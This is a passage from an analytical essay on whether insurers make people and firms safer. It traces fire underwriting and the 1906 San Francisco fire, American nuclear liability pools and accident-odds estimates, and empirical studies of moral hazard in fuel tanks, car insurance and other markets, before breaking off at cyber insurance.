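Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896, and it later took over the electrical code. Its codes have no legal force until a government adopts them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, says state and local governments almost always adopt them because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. That is probably part of the reason, but adopting the codes also saves a town from writing its own, and builders prefer to follow the same rules everywhere.

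After much of central Baltimore burned in 1904, insurers began to realise that competition and political pressure would not let them keep raising premiums to pay for large fires, according to the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks. This gave them another reason to take up prevention, because they could not rely on future customers to cover their losses.

### San Francisco, 1905 and 1906

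In October 1905 engineers working for the Board reported on the fire risk in San Francisco. The US Geological Survey summarised their findings in its study of the 1906 earthquake and fire. In the crowded business district, only 2.2% of the buildings were fireproof, while 68.3% were brick with wooden joists and 29.5% had wooden frames. There were almost no sprinklers, many streets were narrow and the winds were high. The city had enough water, but the engineers thought faults in the pipe network would probably cause the supply to fail in places during an emergency.

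They recommended separate water mains for firefighting and enough valves that one break would cut off no more than a block or two. They also wanted sprinklers in the buildings most likely to spread a fire, and at least eight building inspectors instead of four. They wrote that San Francisco had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up", and gave the fire department much of the credit.

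The city had not built the separate mains when an earthquake struck on 18 April 1906. Six months would hardly have been enough time to build them, even if work had begun at once. The earthquake broke the existing mains and started many fires, which burned for three days. Bogardus (2005) reports that the disaster destroyed more than 28,000 buildings and caused losses of $350 million to $400 million, about half of them insured. The USGS attributed at least 85% of the damage in the city to fire.

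The engineers had been right about the buildings and the pipes, but they had not predicted an earthquake. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 43.00* (2011) reprints a comment, made at the time, that nobody could have foreseen the loss of the water supply, although the danger of a conflagration had been clear. The USGS doubted that firefighters could have controlled so many fires even with water.

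A few buildings suggest that the advice was sound. The United States Mint caught fire on the roof and third floor, but it had its own well and suffered little damage. The Volkman Building had wired glass and metal shutters, and it survived although buildings on three sides burned out. The telephone company's building had excellent window protection, but the fire got in through one unprotected door at the back.

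Although insurers could see the danger, they still had around $200 million at stake in the city six months later. If one insurer had raised its prices or left, another would have taken its customers, and the buildings would have been no safer. Customers could not remove the main danger either, because a merchant could buy shutters but could not lay a water main or rebuild the block across the street. A private water company owned the mains and the building inspectors worked for the city, so an insurer could not influence either by threatening to cancel a merchant's policy.

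Atkinson had had a similar experience in Boston. He wrote to the mayor about plans for a large building with a hundred tons of granite resting on each of several cast-iron girders, and explained how a fire there could spread across the street. The city's inspector agreed that the design was dangerous, but it was legal, so the owners went ahead. Seven years later a fire started in the building, destroyed the one opposite and killed several people.

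After the San Francisco fire, insurers and policyholders argued over what the policies covered, because some excluded earthquake damage. Cuthbert Heath, an underwriter at Lloyd's of London, cabled his representative to "pay all of our policyholders in full", according to PropertyCasualty360's *1906 San Francisco Earthquake Shook Up the Insurance Industry Worldwide* (2006). The National Board of Fire Underwriters had a consulting engineer study the fire, and Engineering News published extracts from his findings in *Report to the National Board of Fire Underwriters* (1906). In 1908 San Francisco's voters approved bonds for a separate high-pressure water system, much like the one the Board's engineers had recommended before the fire.

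### How a town's grade reaches its residents

The Board also developed a way to influence towns that were not its members' customers. Fire Underwriters Survey, which grades Canadian towns, traces the practice to the Board's response to the great city fires. In 1916 the Board published a schedule that sorted American towns into ten classes according to their fire defences. ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, now does most of this grading in the United States. The process has five steps:

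1. ISO reviews the town's fire department, water supply and handling of emergency calls. They are worth up to 50, 40 and 10 points respectively, and a town can earn a few extra points for fire prevention.
2. The total puts the town in a class from 1, the best, to 10.
3. Insurers look up the class when they price a building. Each decides how much weight to give it, and the distance to the nearest hydrant or fire station can matter too.
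4. If the town moves to a better class, some residents and businesses pay lower premiums.
5. The town council can compare those savings with the cost of the improvement.

Suppose a town has 4,000 insured homes with an average premium of $2,000, and a better class would reduce premiums by 3%. Households would save a total of $240,000 a year. A $1 million fire engine that earned the town the better class would pay for itself in a little over four years, not counting the fire damage it prevented. Letting the town's fire defences deteriorate could raise premiums by the same amount.

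This helps with the problem that defeated Atkinson's plan for New York, because no single insurer has to buy the pump. Taxpayers buy it and get their money back through lower premiums. They save every year, including years without a serious fire, so a mayor can defend the fire budget by pointing to those savings rather than to a disaster that may never happen.

The strength of the incentive depends on the size of the discount, though. If insurers charge nearly the same premiums for two classes, a council has little financial reason to move to the better one. Protecting a whole water system against an earthquake might cost far more than residents would ever save on premiums.

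### The objection about prices

Insurers who met to discuss fire risks often agreed on prices as well. Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *National Board Shaped Insurance Market* notes that coordination for the public good could also look like collective control of the market, and that states passed laws to break up rating associations. Other states regulated prices directly, beginning with Kansas in 1909, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. The industry lobbied Congress, which passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945, leaving most insurance regulation to the states. Trout notes that the act still protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not permit boycotts.

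Insurers are usually said to need common data, because most of them see too few fires in any one kind of building to work out the risk from their own records. They could not rely on government figures either. *Statistics of the National Board of Fire Underwriters* (1956) reports that when the Board began to collect detailed statistics, only about 14 of the 48 states required reports directly from individual companies, and those states asked for different things in different forms.

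That is a good reason to share loss records, but insurers can do so without agreeing on a price. American rating bureaus now generally publish expected losses and leave each insurer to add its own expenses and profit.

A stronger argument for common prices is that they make safety conditions harder to avoid. If one insurer charges extra for a warehouse without sprinklers and another does not, the owner can go to the second. But an agreed price list can also deny a careful owner a discount he deserves, which is why Allen started his own company. And insurers who can all raise their prices after a fire have less need to prevent one. The case for sharing data and tests looks much stronger than the case for fixing prices.

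### Who pays for the standards now

Insurers no longer pay for most of this work directly. UL earns most of its income from fees paid by the manufacturers whose products it tests. Its commercial arm, UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024, though a nonprofit that writes standards still controls it. The NFPA, also a nonprofit, earns much of its income by selling codes and training. Insurers sit on its technical committees alongside manufacturers, installers, officials and others, and no group may hold more than a third of the votes. ISO began as an association of insurers but is now part of Verisk, a listed company that sells them data.

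UL charges manufacturers for certification, so no insurer has to pay for tests that help its rivals. But like the Manchester boiler inspectors, UL does not pay the claim when a product it has certified burns down a factory. It does have a reputation to protect, since its mark would lose much of its value if insurers and building officials stopped trusting it. FM also charges manufacturers for certification, but it insures many of the buildings that contain the products, so it may have to pay for the damage if a sprinkler it has approved fails in one of them.

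## Pools and mutuals for very rare disasters: nuclear insurance

The insurers that took on nuclear power in the 1950s had no accidents to study, whereas boiler insurers saw explosions every year and Atkinson could study nearly two thousand factory fires. Nuclear insurers have now covered American reactors for almost seventy years, and only one reactor accident in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has led to large claims from the public. Their record is therefore a good test of whether bearing losses can keep an insurer watching through a long quiet period.

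### Why no insurer would cover a reactor alone

American companies could build nuclear plants from 1954, and they soon asked liability insurers for $50 million to $100 million of cover. In his 1959 paper for actuaries, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, Butler recalls that a $5 million policy was "a big deal" at the time. He guessed that the world's insurers together would have offered at most $20 million for any one risk.

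Nobody knew how bad a reactor accident could be. In 1957 a report for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, estimated that the complete meltdown of a large reactor might kill between zero and 3,400 people and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the odds, and the rest put them between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for each large reactor each year. At those odds, a fair premium for $60 million of cover would have been between six cents and $600 a year. Premiums that small would not have made the business worthwhile, and insurers who doubted the experts had no other basis for setting a price.

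Insurers also worried about paying several times for the same accident. Victims might sue the utility, the reactor's builder and a dozen suppliers, and one insurer might have sold policies to several of them.

In 1956 the insurers formed two liability pools, one for stock companies and one for mutuals. Between them, 246 companies and their reinsurers put up $60 million for each reactor. About 70% of this came from the members, so an average member stood to lose roughly $170,000. Earlier pools had lost money because members kept the good risks and passed the bad ones to the pool. This time the members agreed to insure reactors only through the pools. From 1958 they also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary business liability policies, so those policies could no longer be read as covering them. The exclusion is now universal in American property and liability insurance, according to *Nuclear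 Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 summary by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### What the Price-Anderson Act did

Sixty million dollars was less than 1% of the worst loss in the 1957 report, and companies did not want to build reactors if the rest could fall on them. Congress wanted to remove that obstacle and to make sure that victims could collect, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, explain. The act, which became law in September 1957, had four main parts:

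1. The operator of a large reactor had to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was $60 million.
2. The operator's cover also protected anyone else who might be liable. Butler gives the example of an aeroplane's owner, if the aeroplane crashed into a reactor.
3. The government would pay up to $500 million more.
4. Nobody owed the victims anything above the total of $560 million.

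The second part made the insurers' work easier. Victims claim on one policy for each site, whoever caused the accident, so the pool gets the whole benefit of a safer plant, up to its policy limit. But the maker of a faulty valve then has less reason to worry about claims from people living near the reactor.

The cap on liability weakens the operator's reason to take care, much as a shortage of assets does for a judgment-proof firm. Abolishing the cap would not have solved this completely, because victims could still have collected no more than the reactor's owner was worth. Wood, a former NRC analyst, makes this point in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981), although he argues that the cap was too low.

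Congress later moved most of the financial burden from taxpayers to the operators. In the 1970s it created a second layer of cover, which operators pay for only after an accident. According to American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), as the stock companies' pool is now called, this layer and private insurance together eventually provided more cover than the government had originally promised.

### Who pays after an accident today

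The NRC's figures from July 2025 give these layers:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | $500 million for each site | ANI's members and their reinsurers |
| Deferred premiums | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors | All operators of large reactors |
| Surcharge, if claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million | The same operators |
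| Anything more | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

These amounts seem to be current. The NRC adjusts the deferred premium for inflation every five years and last did so in 2023. In March 2026, an ANI engineer still gave the primary limit as $500 million and the second layer as just over $16 billion. The act runs until the end of 2065.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million. The operators share the other $4.5 billion equally among 95 reactors, so they owe about $47 million per reactor, and a company with ten reactors owes $474 million. If the damage is $20 billion, they owe the full $158 million per reactor plus the surcharge. The two layers and the surcharge come to about $16.3 billion, and Congress has to decide what to do about the remaining $3.7 billion.

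The operator that had the accident owes the same deferred premium as everyone else. In the $5 billion case, the owner of a single reactor would pay about 1% of the damage to the public. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, proposed charging safer plants less. They modelled a utility deciding when to install safety equipment that would cut the chance of an accident by a tenth. With a deferred premium of $65 million, the utility would wait 3.6 years if every plant paid the same, but only 1.7 years if installing the equipment cut its share by 30%. The numbers depend on guesses about costs and about what state regulators would let the utility charge its customers, but the direction of the effect seems right. Congress has since raised the deferred premium about thirtyfold, from $5 million in 1987, and has kept it the same for every plant.

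### How ANI watches reactors

ANI is a joint underwriting association. It is believed to be the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to a letter its vice president for underwriting wrote for the Department of Energy (Palaia, 2021). ANI's members keep about two-thirds of the risk on each policy and pass the rest to reinsurers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024).

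At first the pools had very small staffs. They inspected plants jointly and reimbursed member companies for the engineers they borrowed. ANI now employs its own engineers and specialists in radiation protection. They inspect sites, review incidents and planned changes, and write guidance for operators, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*. They also recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller.

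Their inspections have a narrower purpose than a safety regulator's. In *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, ANI's Seth Breitmaier says his engineers aim to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend itself if one comes. They look at how a plant monitors its releases and groundwater, handles and ships waste, prevents fires and prepares for emergencies. They also check how it measures workers' radiation doses. Good dose records do little to prevent a meltdown, but ANI insures claims by contract workers, and the records help to defeat weak lawsuits.

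ANI's claims help to explain this choice. The nuclear pools paid about $522 million from 1957 to 2018, according to the American Nuclear Society, and only about $71 million of that was for Three Mile Island. The rest averages more than $7 million a year. So although major reactor accidents have been extremely rare, ANI has had fairly steady smaller claims on its various policies, which its engineers could work to prevent.

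The inspections also affect what operators pay. ANI sets a base premium according to the reactor's size and the people and property nearby, so a data centre next door can raise it. Once a plant has run for two years, ANI applies an Engineering Rating Factor. Dubin and Rothwell reported that in 1987 the factor could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, depending on radiation exposure, the plant's record with the regulator, significant incidents and the soundness of the containment building.

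This is a weak incentive. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If the old range still applied to that amount, the best plant would pay $880,000 and the worst $1.43 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that $550,000 difference in about fourteen hours. In the 1980s, utilities could also usually pass the premium on to their customers. A manager might still dislike explaining a surcharge to the board, but few plants are likely to buy expensive equipment to avoid one.

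The factor seems to separate better plants from worse ones. In 2022, Gudgel compared it with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's inspection body. Trout describes this comparison and says the factor correlates with both. This is evidence that ANI can observe the risk it insures, which many insurers cannot. But ANI counts a plant's regulatory record when it sets the factor, so the factor would partly agree with the NRC's reports anyway. The correlation with INPO's index, which is usually private, is stronger evidence. Neither correlation can show that ANI noticed a danger before the NRC and INPO did, or that its ratings made any plant safer.

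ANI can also refuse to insure. According to Palaia's letter, it has routinely turned away contractors at Department of Energy sites because many of the sites have operated for decades, with long histories of trouble and lawsuits, and ANI could not tell old contamination from new. These refusals were sensible underwriting, but they didn't make the sites safer, and the sites could keep running because the government covers their liability.

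### Refunds that arrive ten years later

ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve that it can spend only on claims and related expenses. It holds the money for ten years and then returns part of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. In 1983, for example, it refunded 37% of the premiums that operators had paid in 1973.

This makes a pool of mostly commercial insurers work rather like a mutual. An operator that pays $1.5 million, the average premium for a site in 2025, has about $1.1 million of it in the reserve and will get more of that back if no plant has a large claim. The operator's own record has little effect on its refund, though, because the whole industry shares the benefit of its good behaviour.

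The reserve also changes who bears the losses. ANI insured 58 reactor sites at the start of 2019. With that many sites and 2025 premiums, ten years of contributions would total about $650 million, more than the $500 million policy limit for one site. So the operators' own money could pay for many smaller claims, and possibly for most of a very large one, before the member insurers lost much of theirs. The insurers therefore have less to gain from preventing losses than the policy limit suggests, and the operators as a group have more.

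### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pools' staff arrived the next day and soon opened an office to pay families' evacuation costs. They paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants, and some families sent back what they had not spent. In 1981 the insurers settled the main lawsuits over economic losses for $25 million. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of cover.

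The accident cost the reactor's owner, General Public Utilities, far more. Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup cost at about $1 billion. The company also had to buy replacement electricity and arranged to borrow up to $412 million for this. Regulators did not let it earn a return on the undamaged reactor next door until that reactor restarted in October 1985.

The liability insurers' bill was therefore equal to about 7% of the cost of the cleanup alone. They had much less money at stake in this accident than the owner, whose stake had not been enough to prevent it. Three Mile Island also made regulators worry that an owner might be unable to afford the cleanup after an accident. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating each site.

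### NEIL and the inspectors from other plants

Only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides the cleanup cover. NEIL is a mutual owned by the companies that operate reactors, and it insures damage to the plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. In the 1980s the shutdown cover started only after 26 weeks, so operators still had a strong reason to avoid ordinary breakdowns.

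The rating agency AM Best (2024) reports that NEIL aims to keep enough money to pay for two accidents at its full policy limit. If that money runs out, NEIL can demand ten times the annual premium from each member, although it has never done so. It employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. NEIL has more reason than ANI to worry about damage to the reactor itself, because it would pay heavily for an accident like Three Mile Island, which wrecked the plant but did relatively little damage to the neighbours.

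NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO, which the utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each member, and it reports its findings to that member's chief executive. The NRC requires cleanup insurance, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL sells it only to INPO's members, so an operator that left INPO would have trouble keeping its licence.

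*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO used its influence. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years without much effect. After the closure, it took its complaints about the management to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards. Executives at other utilities had made it clear that they would not tolerate a company that endangered them all. This pressure was harsher than a 30% surcharge, but the board acted only after the regulator had closed the plant.

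Deferred premiums give operators a financial reason to inspect each other's reactors together. Suppose every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up all the deferred premiums. Halving that chance at one badly run reactor would save the owner of another reactor only $7,900 a year on average, too little to justify sending its own inspectors. All the operators together would save about $750,000 a year, which could pay for a joint inspection.

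But this cannot be why the utilities created INPO. In 1979 the deferred premium was at most $5 million per reactor, so the same improvement would have saved each owner $250 a year. A much bigger reason to cooperate was that another meltdown anywhere might lead the government to close all their plants. Shared insurance probably helped keep INPO's members together, but even without it, fear of closure would have given them good reason to inspect each other.

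### Did insurers know the odds better than the government?

Trout thinks that nuclear insurers have priced the risk well. He reports that premiums in 1981 implied a serious accident about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one in every 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study based on the record of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer.

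The calculation he cites is by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They were studying for the NRC whether utilities could jointly insure the cost of dismantling reactors, and they needed to know how often accidents would happen. No insurer had told them that the odds were 1 in 400. They worked backwards from the premiums:

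*P* × *A* = *R* × *F* × (1 − *N*) / *S*

*P* is the yearly chance of a major accident and *R* is the yearly premium. *N* is the share of the premium spent on expenses, *F* is the share of losses from major accidents, and *S* is the insurer's loss from one such accident. *A* is everything else that affects the premium, including refunds, investment income and the extra that insurers charge for taking a risk.

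The average premium for ANI's liability cover was $380,000, expenses took 30% of it, and major accidents caused 99% of reactor losses. Chernick and colleagues assumed that a major accident would cost ANI between $73 million and $93 million. These figures put *P* × *A* between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353, and it equals the chance of an accident only if *A* is 1.

The 1 in 400 figure is probably too high. If ANI later refunded 37% of the premium, as it did in 1983, only 33% was left for claims after expenses, and the implied chance falls to between 1 in 590 and 1 in 750. If half of that 33% compensated the insurers for taking such an uncertain risk, the chance falls to between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 1,500. These adjustments ignore ten years of interest, and the one for uncertainty is a guess. Still, modest allowances for refunds and risk would be enough to make 1 in 400 several times too high.

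Two other estimates used the same approach, with quite different results:

| Premiums | Estimate by | Share assumed for expenses | Implied yearly chance | Kind of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Herbert Denenberg, reported by Wood | 42% | 1 in 1,700 | Costs the public at least $40 million |
| 1981 | Chernick and colleagues | 30% | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353, before adjustments | Costs the insurer $73 million to $93 million |
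| Mid-1980s | Dubin and Rothwell | 60% | About 1 in 110 | Costs the insurer about $35 million |

The accidents in the table all involve large claims from the public. The government's figure of 1 in 20,000 was for a core melting, which might not harm anyone outside the plant, so the two are only roughly comparable.

The 1981 comparison also has a timing problem. The government's study came out four years before Three Mile Island, and the premiums date from two years after it. By then anyone could get a similar answer from the accident record alone. Chernick and colleagues counted one serious accident in 416 reactor-years at large American reactors of the usual type.

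Denenberg's estimate is a fairer test because he made it in 1973, at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island itself. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of cover and less for each further million, down to $1,000 for every million above $40 million. He subtracted 42% of that $1,000 for expenses, which left $580 to cover a possible loss of $1 million and implied odds of about 1 in 1,700. Wood warns that this is probably higher than the insurers' real estimate. The price stopped falling at $1,000 although larger accidents were surely less likely, and the pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less. The insurers would presumably have charged the same amount if they had thought the odds were one in a million.

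The 1973 prices implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year for an accident the size of Three Mile Island, with $25 million in claims. That accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. Wood calculates that the government's study implied odds of 1 in 33,000 for an accident of that size, which would have made the chance of one that soon only 1.5%. He concludes that the insurers were wrong by a factor of two and the government by far more. One accident cannot prove that the insurers were right, but it makes the government's figure very hard to believe.

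In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated from very limited data that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Commission published neither estimate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. It wanted nuclear power to succeed and, unlike the insurers, did not have to set a premium. The insurers set theirs to allow for the experts being badly wrong.

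The later record is less favorable to the insurers. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another meltdown, whereas a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, which explains some of the gap. But by 1985 the NRC had raised its estimate of a core melt to about 1 in 3,300 reactor-years, while premiums implied a serious accident about once in 110. Dubin and Rothwell thought that insurers either had very high administrative costs or saw far more danger than the regulator did, or both. The high premiums of 1973 seem to be much better evidence that insurers were sensibly cautious about an unknown risk than that they could measure it.

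### How much credit the insurers deserve

ANI, NEIL, INPO and the NRC all inspect the same plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes ANI's visits as a supplement to the NRC's and INPO's, and ANI keeps in touch with both to avoid duplicating their work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also ordered new control-room displays, emergency procedures and emergency centres, and owners had just watched a utility come close to ruin. Because so many influences acted at once, the absence of another meltdown can't show what any one of them contributed.

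ANI's policy limit suggests that its share was small. The limit is $500 million, and studies for American plants put the cost to the public of a severe accident at $6 billion to $57 billion, so ANI would pay between less than 1% and 8% of it. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage. ANI's limit has risen from $60 million in 1957, but Trout notes that it has not grown substantially after inflation.

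Suppose each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that would cost ANI its full limit, and ANI's engineers cut that chance by a tenth beyond what the NRC and INPO achieve. ANI would expect to save $5,000 a year per site, which would pay for little of an engineer's time. If such an accident did $20 billion of damage, the same reduction would be worth $200,000 a year per site to society.

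Yet ANI has kept inspecting, partly for the same reason as Hartford. The law makes operators buy the cover, and the premium pays for the engineers. ANI also has no competitor to undercut it by dropping inspections, and its engineers help prevent or defeat the smaller claims it does face. The chance of paying $500 million for a meltdown is another reason to inspect, but it probably would not have been enough to sustain the inspections by itself.

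## Whether insured firms have fewer accidents

The selection problem in the boiler figures affects every study of insured firms. These firms might have fewer accidents because insurers make them safer, because careful firms are more eager to buy insurance, or because insurers turn careless firms away.

Suppose 500 careful firms each have a 1% chance of an accident every year and 500 careless firms each have a 3% chance. Together they have an average of 20 accidents a year. If insurers cover all the careful firms and reject the others, insured firms have 5 of those accidents and uninsured firms have 15. Insurance appears to cut the risk by two-thirds, even though the total is still 20. Insurance could also look harmful, because a firm that knows its plant is dangerous has more reason to buy cover.

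Researchers could settle whether insurance reduces accidents by insuring half the firms at random and counting accidents in both halves, including at firms the insurers would have preferred to reject. The closest practical substitute is a change in the law that removes firms' choice about whether to insure. Researchers can then compare the change in accidents where the law changed with the change in similar places where it stayed the same.

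### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks corrode, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s the American government required petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. They could buy private insurance with a policy limit of at least $1 million or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds financed mainly through fuel taxes. State funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or thirty years old, and nearly every owner joined.

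By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and carried on. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change:

| State | Cover after 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 |
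|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. With 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs over eight years.

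Prices explain much of this. One large insurer, Zurich, charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and his co-authors estimate that this would cost about $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner in the Illinois fund would face the same cost but save nothing on premiums.

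Careful owners could not set themselves apart by choosing private insurance, because every owner had used the cheap state fund and had to leave it. Insurers could still reject applicants, and in 1997 one refused to cover a typical steel system from 1975. But a station could not legally operate without cover, so a refusal could take a bad tank out of use, a power British boiler insurers did not have in 1870.

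Yin and colleagues also included closed stations in their figures, so leaky sites did not drop out of the count when they shut. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that eventually shut. Michigan did not close a larger share of its stations than Illinois did, but the ones it closed had leaked more.

The study has weaknesses. Among stations that stayed open throughout, Michigan's had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as Illinois's, so Michigan had more room to improve. The margins of error were calculated as if each of the thousands of stations were a separate test, although only one state changed its policy, and outcomes in two states can diverge for reasons unrelated to insurance. The study recommends repeating the analysis in the nine states that later closed their funds.

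Michigan's experience is good evidence that a premium based on the condition of the tank works better than a flat fee. It can't show that insured stations are safer than uninsured ones, because the law required all of them to have cover. In theory, insured stations should be safer, because many petrol stations are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the damage they might cause. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can make such firms careful where fines do not.

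### Drivers who agree to be watched

Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studies an American car insurer that offered new customers a plug-in device for their cars. The device recorded mileage, speed, harsh braking and night driving for up to six months, and drivers with good results got a discount at renewal. Customers could refuse the device, so the monitored drivers were bound to include many who already drove well.

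To separate the effect of monitoring from this selection, Jin and Vasserman compared claims by the same drivers during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same period. The volunteers made 23% fewer claims in the monitored term than later, which implies a reduction of about 30% for a full six months with the device.

During the first six months, monitored drivers each made 0.014 fewer claims on average than similar unmonitored drivers. More careful driving accounted for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and selection for the rest. Simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the benefit of monitoring by more than half.

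Claims rose again after the device was removed. That is good evidence that the monitoring had worked, but it also means that six months of it did not make people permanently safer drivers. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and the others might have found it harder to change their driving.

### Swiss fire insurance

Nineteen Swiss cantons had a public monopoly on insuring buildings in the 1990s, while private companies competed in the other seven. In *The Limits of Competition* (1996), the economist Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg found that the monopolies charged 70% less for very similar cover, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates.

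A building's location determined which system covered it, so careful owners could not choose the monopoly without moving. But cantons differ in other ways. Uri and Valais, which had competing insurers, are high in the Alps, and their buildings may face different dangers. The price gap is also weak evidence about safety, because private companies spent much more on sales and administration.

German states abolished similar monopolies in the 1990s. Within five years, small customers were paying about 50% more, and insurers had drastically cut their contributions to fire prevention. The cuts are consistent with Atkinson's problem in New York, where no single insurer would have gained enough from fire protection to pay for it. They support the claim that monopolies spend more on prevention, but it is harder to say how many fires the extra money prevented.

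### Cars, pollution and company directors

The best-known evidence that insurance can increase deaths also comes from cars. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used American data from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They examined how road deaths changed with the drop in uninsured drivers that followed the new laws. Comparing states directly would prove little, because states with many uninsured drivers also differ from other states in many other ways.

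Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points. For each extra 1% of drivers who got insurance, traffic deaths rose by about 2%. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the increase to moral hazard among people who bought insurance only because they had to.

The direction of the estimate is believable, but its size is hard to accept. If the newly insured 1% of drivers had been responsible for 1% of deaths, they would have had to become three times as dangerous to raise the total by 2%. Even if they were already three times as dangerous as the average driver, their share of deaths would have had to rise by two-thirds. And if the estimate were right, the laws should have raised deaths by nearly 5%. When Cohen and Dehejia tested that directly, the results changed sign depending on the years they used and whether they allowed for enforcement. Cohen and Dehejia suggest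 that people who stayed uninsured drove more cautiously because they were now breaking the law, which would hide part of the effect.

*On the Road Again* looks at the amount of cover instead. In American states between 1982 and 2006, higher compulsory minimums were associated with higher death rates, as Trout's link between policy limits and moral hazard would predict.

Car insurers in those years could see a customer's accidents and speeding tickets but not his everyday driving. The monitored drivers, whose insurer could see that, made fewer claims. This difference helps reconcile the two sets of results. Insurance probably makes drivers somewhat more careless when the insurer can't watch them, and an insurer that can watch them can reverse at least some of that.

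Pollution insurance in China seems to have had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues report in *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (2022) that firms' environmental performance got worse after they bought liability cover. This result is harder to interpret than the Michigan case, where nobody had a choice about cover, because firms that expect to pollute more also have more reason to buy it.

Some insurers make little effort to prevent losses. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) and found that insurers neither monitored how companies were run during the policy nor controlled the cost of defending lawsuits. The interviews don't show how often directors misbehave, but an insurer that does nothing after selling the policy can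 prevent misconduct only through the price it charges or by refusing to sell.

The explanation is probably that managers choose the insurer and spend the shareholders' money on it. A manager has little reason to prefer an insurer that would question his decisions, even if the shareholders would benefit. Large companies also buy their cover in layers from several insurers, so each insurer would get only part of the benefit of monitoring the company. A mill owner in a factory mutual had more reason to accept scrutiny, because he owned the mill and kept the savings.

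### What cyber insurers ask

Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of a computer break-in, which can include investigation, system restoration, customer notification, lost profits, lawsuits and sometimes a ransom. It seems like a good market for loss control, because attacks are common enough to give insurers plenty of claims to learn from, and many small companies know very little about security.

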